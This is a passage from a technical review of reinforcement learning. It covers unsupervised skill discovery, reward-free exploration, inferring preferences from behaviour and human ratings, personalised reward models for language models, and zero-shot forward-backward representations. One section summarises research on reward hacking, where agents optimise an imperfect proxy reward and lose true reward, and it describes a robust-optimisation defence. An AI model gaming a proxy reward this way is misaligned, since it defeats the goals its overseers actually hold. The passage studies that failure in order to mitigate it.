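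Park and colleagues didn't test METRA on Atari or with changing dynamics. They also ran only one learning update every 16 steps on the two walking robots with cameras, and they acknowledge that the method could learn more efficiently from its experience.

### Ruling out unwanted skills

A robot that learns many ways to use a kitchen knife may learn some that nobody wants. A designer can narrow the range of skills by restricting what the discriminator sees. When Eysenbach and colleagues showed the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, DIAYN learned skills that moved the whole body, which helped on a later navigation task. But this kind of restriction does not exclude every unwanted skill, because some skills that move the body can still be dangerous.

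In *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023) ask people which of two runs by the agent they prefer. The agent uses these answers to estimate a score for every state. It then looks for skills only in the region that scores above a threshold, collects more experience there and requests more comparisons. In tests on 2D navigation and simulated robots, it learned varied skills that fit the preferences.

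This gives up part of the separation between skills and preferences. If people later want behaviour from outside the preferred region, the agent may have no skill for it and would need more training. That is probably acceptable when the behaviour is dangerous.

### Finding a skill for a new reward

The simplest way to use a library of learned skills is to run each skill once and keep the one that gets the most reward. This takes few trials with DIAYN, which learns a list of skills, and the best skill is sometimes good enough as it is. When skills are identified by continuous codes, the agent can try only some of them, and the number it needs to try grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

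The agent can also start from the best skill and train it further. Eysenbach and colleagues did this with the half-cheetah, the ant and a one-legged hopper, and all three learned their tasks faster than from random starting weights. The comparison left out the training steps used to learn the skills, which is fair if steps without reward take almost no resources or if many tasks reuse the same skills.

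Some tasks need several skills in a row, so a higher-level controller learns which skill to run next, much like the player of an option keyboard. Eysenbach and colleagues' controller picked a new skill every 10 steps for a half-cheetah jumping hurdles, and every 100 steps for an ant visiting five points in order. It did better in both tasks than standard algorithms that controlled the joints directly. The controller learns from the new reward by trial and error, so it needs more experience than regression does.

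Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, choose a skill without running any of them. The discriminator already provides a reward function for every skill, so the agent can look for the skill whose own reward is most like the new one. It evaluates both rewards on a sample of state pairs, corrects for bonuses that don't affect which policy is best, and calculates

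$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. A perfect match gives a distance of 0, unrelated rewards give 0.71 and exact opposites give 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant makes no difference.

They tested this on a simulated robot arm, using skills learned with another mutual-information method. The table shows the average reward the chosen skill earned before any further training.

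| How the agent chose its skill | New trials needed | Reaching a target | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rewards, with a repeated search | No | 95.9 | 80.2 |
| Trying 10 evenly spaced skills | Yes | 97.3 | 72.1 |
| Trying 10 random skills | Yes | 85.0 | 74.3 |
| A repeated search with trials | Yes | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| Relabelling old runs with the new reward | No | 43.9 | 23.6 |
| Picking at random | No | 16.7 | 51.5 |

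Relabelling means scoring the runs saved from training with the new reward and choosing the skill that produced the best one. It needs no new runs, but on pushing it did worse than choosing a skill at random. A possible reason is that skills change during training, so an old run may no longer show what its skill does.

Matching rewards reduces the number of trials more than it improves the choice of skill. In a simulated kitchen, it found skills as good as those from the repeated search with trials on three of four tasks, but on the fourth, a light switch, it scored 182 to 187, compared with 208 for the search. It also requires more than the other methods, because the agent needs the reward function itself, in a form it can evaluate for any pair of states, and a rough idea of which states are possible. An agent that only sees rewards as it earns them can still use regression or trials.

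Adeniji and colleagues also matched one skill to each stage of longer tasks. The best version of their method beat a trained higher-level controller on all six of these tasks, for example by 88.2 to 42.8 in the harder of two tasks with a barrier. However, they divided each task into stages of equal length and gave the method a separate reward function for each stage. Choosing each stage's skill by trial did better on two of the six tasks.

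### Which rewards the skills cover

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) ask whether a library that maximises mutual information contains a best policy for every reward. They describe each policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each state, which is the successor representation scaled to sum to 1. These shares determine the policy's value under any reward that depends only on the state.

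The achievable sets of shares form a solid with flat sides and corners. Every reward has a best choice at at least one corner, and each corner is a best choice for some reward, so a complete library would have a policy for each corner.

Mutual information is the average KL divergence between each skill's shares and the library's average shares. To maximise it, the agent keeps only the policies farthest from that average, which are always at corners. Every skill is therefore optimal for some reward, but the library can omit some corners. Suppose an agent can choose among three policies, or mixtures of them, in a world of three rooms.

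| Policy | Share in room A | Share in room B | Share in room C | KL divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The library that maximises mutual information uses policies 1 and 2 equally, which gives average shares of 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05. Policy 3 is so close to this average that adding it would lower the mutual information. But if a new task gives reward only in room C, policy 3 gets twice as much as either of the others.

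Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, barring unusual coincidences in the distances, such a library has no more distinct skills than there are states, so asking for more only produces duplicates. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there could be about a million corners but at most ten skills.

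The same library is, in one sense, the best possible starting point for learning. Suppose the agent starts from shares $\rho$ and moves to new shares $\rho^*$ once it knows the reward $r$. Its total loss is

$$\max_{\rho^+} \mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \parallel \rho)$$

The first two terms measure the reward the agent misses compared with the best policy, and the last penalizes how far it moves from its starting point. If the agent adapts as well as it can and an adversary picks the reward, the average of the skills is the starting point with the smallest loss. In the example, no policy is more than 0.46 from the average, but an agent that started from policy 1 would be 2.46 away from policy 2.

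The theorem assumes that the agent can directly adjust the share of time it spends in each state, a procedure that Eysenbach and colleagues themselves call "somewhat unrealistic". A real agent adjusts the parameters of a policy and finds out by experiment how this changes the time it spends in each state. The theorem therefore gives a reason to fine-tune from a skill library, but it doesn't predict how much time fine-tuning will save.

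### The data needed to prepare for every reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) guarantee that an agent can explore without rewards and then produce a nearly optimal policy for any reward function, without interacting with the environment again. Their method doesn't store skills for later use.

The agent sets itself the task of reaching each state at each time step and learns a collection of policies for doing so. It runs policies drawn at random from this collection, uses the data to estimate the dynamics, and plans with the estimate whenever it is given a reward function. It can ignore states that every policy has only a tiny chance of reaching, since they can't add much to the total reward.

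Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $\epsilon$ the permitted loss. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the number of episodes the agent needs is

| Task | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Any reward, enough for Jin and colleagues' algorithm | $H^5 S^2 A / \epsilon^2$ |
| Any reward, the minimum for any algorithm | $H^2 S^2 A / \epsilon^2$ |
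| One reward known in advance | $H^2 S A / \epsilon^2$ |

Preparing for every reward therefore takes at least about $S$ times as much data as preparing for one. For rewards it hasn't seen, the agent has to estimate the probability of every possible next state after each action, whereas for a single reward it needs only an estimate of how good the next state will be on average.

With a thousand states, even an ideal reward-free explorer would need about a thousand rewards before it used less experience overall than an agent that learned each one from scratch. Under the guarantee for Jin and colleagues' own algorithm, that number is $H^3$ times higher, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, so ten-step episodes would require a million rewards. These are worst-case figures, and most sets of rewards that people care about have more in common than the worst case assumes.

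The number of states matters less if the agent knows a good set of features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) studies environments where the dynamics and rewards are linear in $d$ known features. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound for exploration with linear features that doesn't include the number of states. Ignoring logarithms, it is of order $d^3 H^6 / \epsilon^2$. The agent still has to get these features, and those learned by VISR and METRA aren't guaranteed to meet the conditions for the bound.

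## Learning the preferences from behaviour and from human ratings, 2021 to 2026

A separate preference vector helps only if the agent can get the weights. Most of the agents described so far got them from a designer or fitted them to observed rewards. In everyday use, an agent may have neither source. Few commuters could say that distance matters 1.5 times as much as coffee, and even fewer would want to score every step of a journey. But commuters do choose routes and can say which of two was better, and an agent can try to infer the weights from those choices and comparisons.

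### Learning from other agents without their rewards

*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) learns agents' preferences from their behaviour. One of its examples is a self-driving car that can watch the drivers around it. They have different destinations and tastes, so the car shouldn't simply copy them, but they all respond to the same road. The method, ΨΦ-learning, takes a record of what other agents did in each state, labelled by agent but without rewards. It learns one set of reward features $\phi$ shared by all the agents. For each agent $k$, it also learns successor features $\psi^k$ (the predicted totals of those features) and a preference vector $w^k$.

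It does this with two training losses. The behaviour-cloning loss assumes that an agent usually, but not always, takes the action with the highest value:

$$\pi^k(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\psi^k(s,a) \cdot w^k\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\psi^k(s,a') \cdot w^k\right)}$$

The loss is the average of $-\log \pi^k(a \mid s)$ over the actions the agent took. If a driver turns left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, the best fit makes left worth $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ more than right.

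This fits the values but doesn't say where the reward comes from. For that, the method uses the Bellman equation for successor features in reverse. Ordinary learning starts from known features and finds $\psi$. Here the agent already has an estimate of $\psi^k$ and looks for features that would explain it, by reducing the inverse temporal-difference loss:

$$\left\lVert \psi^k(s,a) - \phi(s,a) - \gamma\, \psi^k(s',a') \right\rVert$$

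Suppose there is one feature, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the estimates are 9 for the second-to-last step of a trip and 10 for the last. The feature must then be $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ on the second-to-last step and 10 on the last, so whatever the driver wanted was at the end of the trip. The method alternates between the two losses. Because all agents share the same $\phi$, they can differ only in their weights and policies. Multiplying $\phi$ by $w^k$ gives an estimate of agent $k$'s reward.

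The learner has its own task and does see its own rewards. It fits its own weights $w$ and adjusts the shared features $\phi$ so that $\phi \cdot w$ matches those rewards. It also learns successor features for its own policy. It then acts by generalised policy improvement (GPI), using its own weights to score its own policy and everyone else's. The learner can therefore use another driver's policy at a junction where it helps, without sharing that driver's goals.

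Filos and colleagues extend the earlier bound on GPI's loss to cover learned features. If the features describe every reward to within $\delta_r$ per step, the extra loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(2\delta_r + \frac{\delta_r}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 240 times $\delta_r$, so an error of 0.01 per step could lower the return by 2.4. The bound also assumes that the other agents act optimally for their own rewards, which real drivers often don't.

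### Coins, traffic and fruit

To test the inferred rewards, Filos and colleagues trained a new agent on them and measured its score under the true rewards. In the table, 1 is the score of the same kind of agent trained on the true rewards. The environments were a simulated roundabout, a 7 × 7 grid with coloured coins, and FruitBot, a game from the ProcGen benchmark that the agent sees only as pixels.

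| Method | Roundabout | Coin grid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temporal-difference learning | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Soft Q imitation learning | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Copying actions directly | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Only the first two methods infer a reward, and the new method was the better of these two in every environment. In FruitBot, however, all four methods did only about a third as well as the agent with the true rewards, and direct copying did slightly better than the other three. Each figure is an average of three runs.

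The full method, ΨΦ-learning, which also uses the learner's own rewards, was tested in three versions of a motorway environment. When the other cars had the same goal as the learner, pure imitation learned fastest, though ΨΦ-learning was competitive. When the other cars stood still, imitation did very badly, while ΨΦ-learning did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. In the most realistic version, where drivers had a mixture of preferred speeds, lanes and following distances, ΨΦ-learning clearly did best. It also beat the alternatives in the game FruitBot.

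In the coin grid, the learner watched agents that collected either red or green coins, and was then tested for transfer on tasks with different combinations of likes and dislikes.

| Task | ΨΦ-learning, no practice | ΨΦ-learning, 1 episode | Soft Q imitation, 1 episode | Soft Q imitation, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green both good | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Red good, green bad | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
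| Red bad, green good | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Both bad | -0.4 | 1.0 | -1.0 | 1.0 |

ΨΦ-learning needed only one episode to fit the new weights by regression. The imitation agent's scores after one episode are consistent with it continuing to collect both colours. This is an easy case for regression because the grid has only three colours of coin and the method learned four features.

Learning from its own experience also helped the agent predict what others would do. In the roundabout, it predicted about 95% of other drivers' actions in data it hadn't trained on, compared with just over 80% for direct copying. The method keeps a separate set of successor features for each observed agent, so the resources it needs grow in proportion to the number of agents.

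### What behaviour leaves open

Different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. In the formula for $\pi^k$, adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state doesn't change any probability. The method therefore can't tell what that amount is, and it may be different in every state. Filos and colleagues prove that the reward they recover for an agent has the form

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{\nu} + F(s) - \gamma F(s')$$

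where $r$ is the true reward, $F$ is an unknown function of the state, and $\nu$ measures how randomly the agent acts.

The terms with $F$ don't change which policy is best. Over a whole trip they add up to $F(s_0) - \gamma F(s_1) + \gamma F(s_1) - \gamma^2 F(s_2) + \dots$, where everything cancels except $F(s_0)$, which the agent can't affect. But they make the recovered reward harder to interpret. A high reward for entering a street might mean that the driver likes the street, or only that it leads somewhere the driver likes.

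Because of the factor $\nu$, behaviour doesn't show how strongly someone cares. If one driver's estimated weights are twice as large as another's, that driver may care twice as much or may just make fewer careless choices. The difference would matter when adding up the two drivers' preferences to plan a shared trip.

Mistakes cause more trouble when they are systematic. Suppose a commuter takes a route of length 4 through a park 90% of the time, although there is a direct route of length 2, and distance has a weight of -1. If the commuter knows both lengths, the park route must be worth $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ more than the direct one to explain the choice, so the park itself must be worth 4.2. If the commuter wrongly believes the direct route has length 4, the park is worth only 2.2, and at a believed length of 6.2 it is worth nothing. Each unit by which the commuter overestimates the direct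 route lowers the inferred value of the park by one unit, and watching more trips of the same kind won't show how much of the choice is due to the mistake and how much to liking the park.

In ΨΦ-learning, the learner is partly protected from the effects of misjudging another driver's tastes, because it fits its own weights to its own rewards and can still use that driver's policy where it helps. An assistant meant to serve the commuter has no such protection. With a weight of 4.2 on the park, a skilled assistant would take the commuter on long detours to see it.

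A robot can learn people's preferences by combining their answers to questions with what it sees them do. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the robot starts with a probability for every possible set of weights, then updates it according to how likely a person with those weights would be to give each demonstration, correction or preference. This is only the paper's starting point, because it requires a list of features in advance and the person may care about something that isn't on it. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), the robot uses people's choices between pairs of demonstrations to learn additional, nonlinear features along with the weights.

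*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking about individual features as well as whole objects, on the hypothesis that this teaches a reward model more effectively. It also describes a case where questions about features make little sense, in which somebody prefers a football to a basketball without an opinion about bounciness, colour or size.

### A weight vector for each person

Developers of language models already collect comparisons on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the preferred answers, then train the language model on those scores. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward and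 $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$.

Learning from human ratings normally produces one reward for everybody. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) consider a prompt where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of people dissatisfied, while one that adapts its answer to the person asking could satisfy everyone.

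They give each person $h$ a preference vector $w_h$ over a shared set of learned features:

$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y) \cdot w_h$$

Here $\phi$ scores a finished answer, so the method doesn't need to predict totals over future steps. The training data are ordinary comparisons, plus anonymous labels that show which ones came from the same rater. The network learns the features and the training raters' weights together. For a new user, the method keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. This is logistic regression, so it has no bad local optima.

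The number of raters turns out to matter more than the number of ratings from each. Suppose $m$ raters give $n$ ratings each. For any one fixed model, Barreto and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, its average loss on those ratings differs from its average loss over the whole population by at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_1}{n} + V_2\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

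Here $V_1$ is how much the loss varies within one person's ratings, on average, and $V_2$ is how much the average loss varies between people. More ratings per person reduce only the first term. If $\delta = 0.05$, both variances are 0.05 and the loss is between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.075 with 100 raters giving 100 ratings each. Unlimited ratings from the same 100 people would only bring it down to 0.074, but with 10,000 raters giving one rating each, it is about 0.009. One rating per person is the best case in this theory, but it would make individual weights hard to learn during training, so a real project would probably want something in between.

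The main experiments used 60,829 training comparisons and a small language model, Gemma 1.1 2B. The users were simulated, and each either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After training on 60 of these users, a version with 32 learned features was tested on predicting the choices of 500 new ones.

| Ratings from the new user | Choices predicted correctly |
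|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single reward model for all users scored 62.6%, so the personal model needs between five and ten ratings to beat it. Most of the benefit arrives by thirty ratings. A system could start each new user with typical weights and adjust them as ratings come in, which would probably avoid the personal model's poor early results.

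Labelling the raters during training was essential. When Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to features from the ordinary reward model, accuracy was only 62.9% after ten ratings. They also gave two large language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten of a user's past ratings and asked them to predict the next choice, but neither did better than chance. In a follow-up test with a user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini got 63.4% right without any past ratings and 62.0% with them, so its predictions seem to have reflected its own judgement rather than the user's. Newer models may use such examples better.

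These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulated users' preferences were weighted sums of features. In a harder test, eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on the opinions of many people, served as the users. After 50 ratings, the personal model matched or clearly beat the alternatives in most cases. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real individuals, who should disagree with each other more than these models do, but they haven't tested the method on real people.

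### From a reward to a tuned language model

Once a user's weights are known, the language model still has to act on them. Training usually balances two aims: a high reward, and staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before this stage of training. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

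where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. This has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

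If we put this into the objective, the terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. For example, if the reference model is equally likely to give two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the tuned model gives the better one 88% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 62% with $\beta = 2$.

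When the reward is a weighted sum, the exponential splits into a product:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \prod_i \exp\left(w_i \phi_i(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

Each factor is the change that tuning for one feature would make, raised to the power of that feature's weight. Suppose tuning for brevity multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by 4, and tuning for accuracy halves them. If both weights are 1, the odds double. If accuracy instead has a weight of 2, its factor becomes 1/4 and the odds stay the same. A negative weight inverts the factor, so the formula can also represent a dislike of a feature.

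### Combining models one word at a time

This suggests a shortcut of tuning one model for each feature, then multiplying their probabilities according to each user's weights. But the formula applies to whole answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, too many to list when calculating $Z(x)$. A language model instead generates one token at a time. The correct probability for the next token is proportional to its reference probability times the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer. For a combined reward, this is the average of a product, which generally differs from the product of the averages.

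For example, suppose an answer can open in two ways, A or B, and each opening has two possible endings. The reference model gives each of the four answers a probability of 25%. The table shows the factor $\exp(\phi_i/\beta)$ for two features.

| Answer | Factor for brevity | Factor for thoroughness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A, short ending | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Opening A, long ending | 1 | 9 | 9 |
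| Opening B, first ending | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Opening B, second ending | 4 | 4 | 16 |

A user with weights of 1 and 1 should get opening A 36% of the time (9/25). But for a model tuned only for brevity, the average factor is 5 after A and 4 after B, so it favours A, as does a model tuned only for thoroughness. Multiplying their first-token probabilities gives odds of 25 to 16, so the response opens with A 61% of the time. Each model's probabilities are calculated as if it will also write the ending it favours, and the two models can't both do so.

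Reweighting also can't create an answer that the reference model never gives, because if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is zero, $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is zero whatever the reward. Language models rarely give a probability of exactly zero unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion needs a reward about $27.6\beta$ higher than the alternatives to become as likely as all of them together. The reference model therefore serves as the skill library, and reweighting can only select from what it can already do.

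Barreto and colleagues point to several methods that build a policy for weights supplied at deployment, including some that average the parameters of models tuned for different rewards and some that steer the model as it generates text. Parameter averaging need not match the formula, since a network's probabilities are not a linear function of its parameters. They tested none of these methods with their personal weights and instead used a simpler one called best-of-$n$. Larger Gemma 2 models generated up to 40 answers to each prompt, and the personal reward model, fitted to 30 ratings, selected one. Simulated users preferred its choice to the shared reward model's more often than the reverse, and its share of wins grew with the number of answers.

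This is reasonable evidence that the weights can guide a choice among finished answers, but it doesn't test whether separately tuned models can be mixed. Best-of-$n$ avoids the error with openings because it scores only complete answers. It can still choose only from what the reference models write, and an answer with a 1% chance per sample appears at least once among 40 samples only about a third of the time.

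### Good skills with the wrong weights

An agent can have excellent skills and still do badly because its weights are wrong. Let $w$ be the true weights and $\hat{w}$ the agent's estimate. Let $\psi^*$ be the feature totals of the best policy for $w$, and $\hat{\psi}$ those of the best policy for $\hat{w}$. Since $\hat{\psi} \cdot \hat{w}$ is at least as large as $\psi^* \cdot \hat{w}$,

$$\psi^* \cdot w - \hat{\psi} \cdot w \le (\psi^* - \hat{\psi}) \cdot (w - \hat{w})$$

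The loss is therefore at most the error in the weights times the distance between the two sets of totals. A larger range of skills can increase that distance. In the coffee-and-food problem, suppose the user likes coffee but mildly dislikes food, so the true weights are (1, -0.5), while the agent believes the weights are (1, 1). A fully skilled agent collects the mixed bundle of 28 coffee and 28 food, which is worth 14 to this user. An agent that could only follow the coffee-only policy would have achieved a value of 30.

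*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* studies reward hacking in agents trained on a proxy, an imperfect substitute for the true reward. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ across the situations a trusted reference policy visits, but can differ by any amount in situations it never visits. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy.

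Some of the paper's test environments show how a proxy can misrepresent the true reward. In a traffic simulation, the proxy rewards vehicle speed, while the true reward is based on commuting time. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy gives infections a weight of 10 and two other features small weights, but leaves out political cost, which also has a weight of 10 in the true reward.

The paper's solution is to train the agent against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. If we scale rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the agent's true improvement over that policy is at least

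$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat{R}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat{R}]^2}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the proxy reward and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies spend their time. Take $r = 0.7$ and an agent that raises the proxy by 2. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the true reward rises by at least 0.69. If $\chi^2$ is 13, the agent has moved much further from familiar behaviour for the same gain, and the true reward could fall by as much as 0.74. The guarantee applies only if the agent stays within situations that the reference policy sometimes visits and if the assumed correlation is right.

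A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. The agent then maximizes reward under the worst weights that fit the correlation. A designer can read those weights to see which features the policy is most likely to neglect.

Across the environments, both versions had better worst-case results than an earlier method that optimises one fixed proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The paper describes their performance on the actual true rewards only as competitive. The designer also has to choose $r$ without knowing its true value, and the selected values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a blood-glucose task. When the researchers evaluated the policies with true-reward features that were missing during training, the version based on known features lost much of its advantage, while the general version's performance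 barely changed.

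## Policies for any reward without further training, 2021 to 2026

Most of the agents described so far relied on features that a designer had chosen, or needed more training once they received a new reward. Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to avoid both. The agent first learns from experience without rewards. When it later receives a reward function, it has to produce a good policy with no further training or planning.

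Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) remark in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that if practicality didn't matter, the agent could simply list every possible reward, up to some level of precision, and learn the best policy for each one. A practical method has to save work by using what these policies have in common.

### Time spent in each region

The successor representation counts a policy's visits to every state. This doesn't work for a robot that moves through continuous space, because it almost never returns to exactly the same point. The successor measure counts time in regions instead. For any region $X$, it is the expected discounted number of future steps that the agent will spend there:

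$$M^{\pi}(s,a,X) = p_1(X) + \gamma\, p_2(X) + \gamma^2 p_3(X) + \dots$$

Here $p_k(X)$ is the probability that the agent is in $X$ after $k$ steps, if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total over the whole space is 10. If the measure of the kitchen is 4, the agent will spend 40% of its discounted future in the kitchen, and a reward of 1 per step there makes the policy worth 4. For a general reward, the agent multiplies the time in each small region $ds'$ by the reward there and adds up the results:

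$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \int r(s')\, M^{\pi}(s,a,ds')$$

With a successor measure, the reward can be any function of the state and doesn't have to be a weighted sum of features. But like the successor representation, a successor measure is specific to one policy, so an agent would need a great many measures.

### Forward and backward networks

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) compress all these measures into two neural networks. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ represents where the agent will go if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi_z$. The backward network $B(s')$ represents $s'$ as a destination. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the backward network's output as a summary of the possible routes to $s'$. Both networks output $d$ numbers, and the task vector $z$ that selects the policy also has $d$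 numbers.

A forward-backward (FB) representation has to meet two conditions:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds') \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')\, \rho(ds'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z) \cdot z$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data. The product $F \cdot B$ therefore measures how much time a policy spends in a state relative to how common that state is in the data.

Putting the first condition into the formula for $Q$ gives the value of every policy in the family under a new reward $r$:

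$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) = F(s,a,z) \cdot \int r(s')B(s')\,\rho(ds') = F(s,a,z) \cdot z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\left[r(s')B(s')\right]$$

The vector $z_r$ depends only on the reward. The policy with task vector $z_r$ has value $F(s,a,z_r) \cdot z_r$, and by the second condition it always takes the action that maximises this value. Policy improvement therefore can't change it, so it is optimal for $r$. This is why averaging the reward times $B$, as Chen, Hung and colleagues' multi-objective agent did, gives a suitable task vector.

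We can check this on the animal that can open only one of two doors, with food behind the first and water behind the second. Suppose the episode ends on arrival, and half the recorded arrivals are at the food and half at the water. An exact solution needs only two dimensions. $B$ is (1, 0) for food and (0, 1) for water, and $F$ is (2, 0) for the first door and (0, 2) for the second. For the first door and food, $F \cdot B$ is 2, and multiplying by the food's share of the data, one half, gives the correct answer of one visit.

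If food is worth 3 and water 1, the average of reward times $B$ is $z = (1.5, 0.5)$, so the doors are worth 3 and 1. If food and water are both worth 1, $z$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and each door is worth 1, which avoids the overestimate from adding separate optimal values. $F$ doesn't depend on $z$ in this example because the animal makes only one choice, but it does in longer tasks, where later choices also affect which places the agent reaches.

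### Training, step by step

The agent can explore by following policies for random task vectors, or it can learn from data that somebody else recorded. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, a batch of unrelated states $s^+$ from the same data, and a random task vector $z$.
2. For each transition, find the action $a'$ that $\pi_z$ would take in $s'$.
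3. Adjust $F$ and $B$ to reduce the loss below.
4. Adjust $B$ so that its entries stay uncorrelated and similar in size. Otherwise $F$ could double while $B$ halved, with no effect on their product.
5. Move a slowly changing copy of each network, $\bar F$ and $\bar B$, a little way towards the current version.

The loss, in the version that Touati and colleagues used in 2023, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s^+) - \gamma \bar F(s',a',z) \cdot \bar B(s^+)\right)^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')\right]$$

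The squared term makes the prediction for a random state $s^+$ agree with the discounted prediction one step later. The other term raises the prediction for the state the agent reached.

Both terms come from the Bellman equation for the ratio $m = M/\rho$, which should equal $P(s^+ \mid s,a)/\rho(s^+)$ plus the discounted ratio at the next step. Squaring the difference between the two sides produces a product of $F \cdot B$ and $P/\rho$. When $s^+$ is sampled from $\rho$, the average of this product is the average of $F \cdot B$ over the next states in the data, so the agent doesn't need to know $P$ or $\rho$. The agent also learns something about reaching a destination from every transition, because each one ends in some state.

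When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, the agent can't compare them all in step 2, so a third network learns to choose the action with the highest $F \cdot z$.

### Where the features and the tasks come from

In this method, $B$ serves as the reward features, and $F$ contains the successor features of $B$, up to a rescaling. The same loss trains both networks and favours the features that best describe the agent's long-run movements, so designers don't have to choose $B$. Outputting zero everywhere doesn't minimise this loss, so the method avoids the collapse that can affect ordinary successor-feature training.

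The agent still trains on tasks, though nobody specifies their rewards. For each random vector $z$, it learns the best policy for some reward. In the two-door example, training on $z = (1.5, 0.5)$ amounts to training on a reward of 3 for food and 1 for water. Touati and Ollivier draw $z$ from a rescaled Gaussian distribution and suggest using a distribution of likely tasks if the designer knows one.

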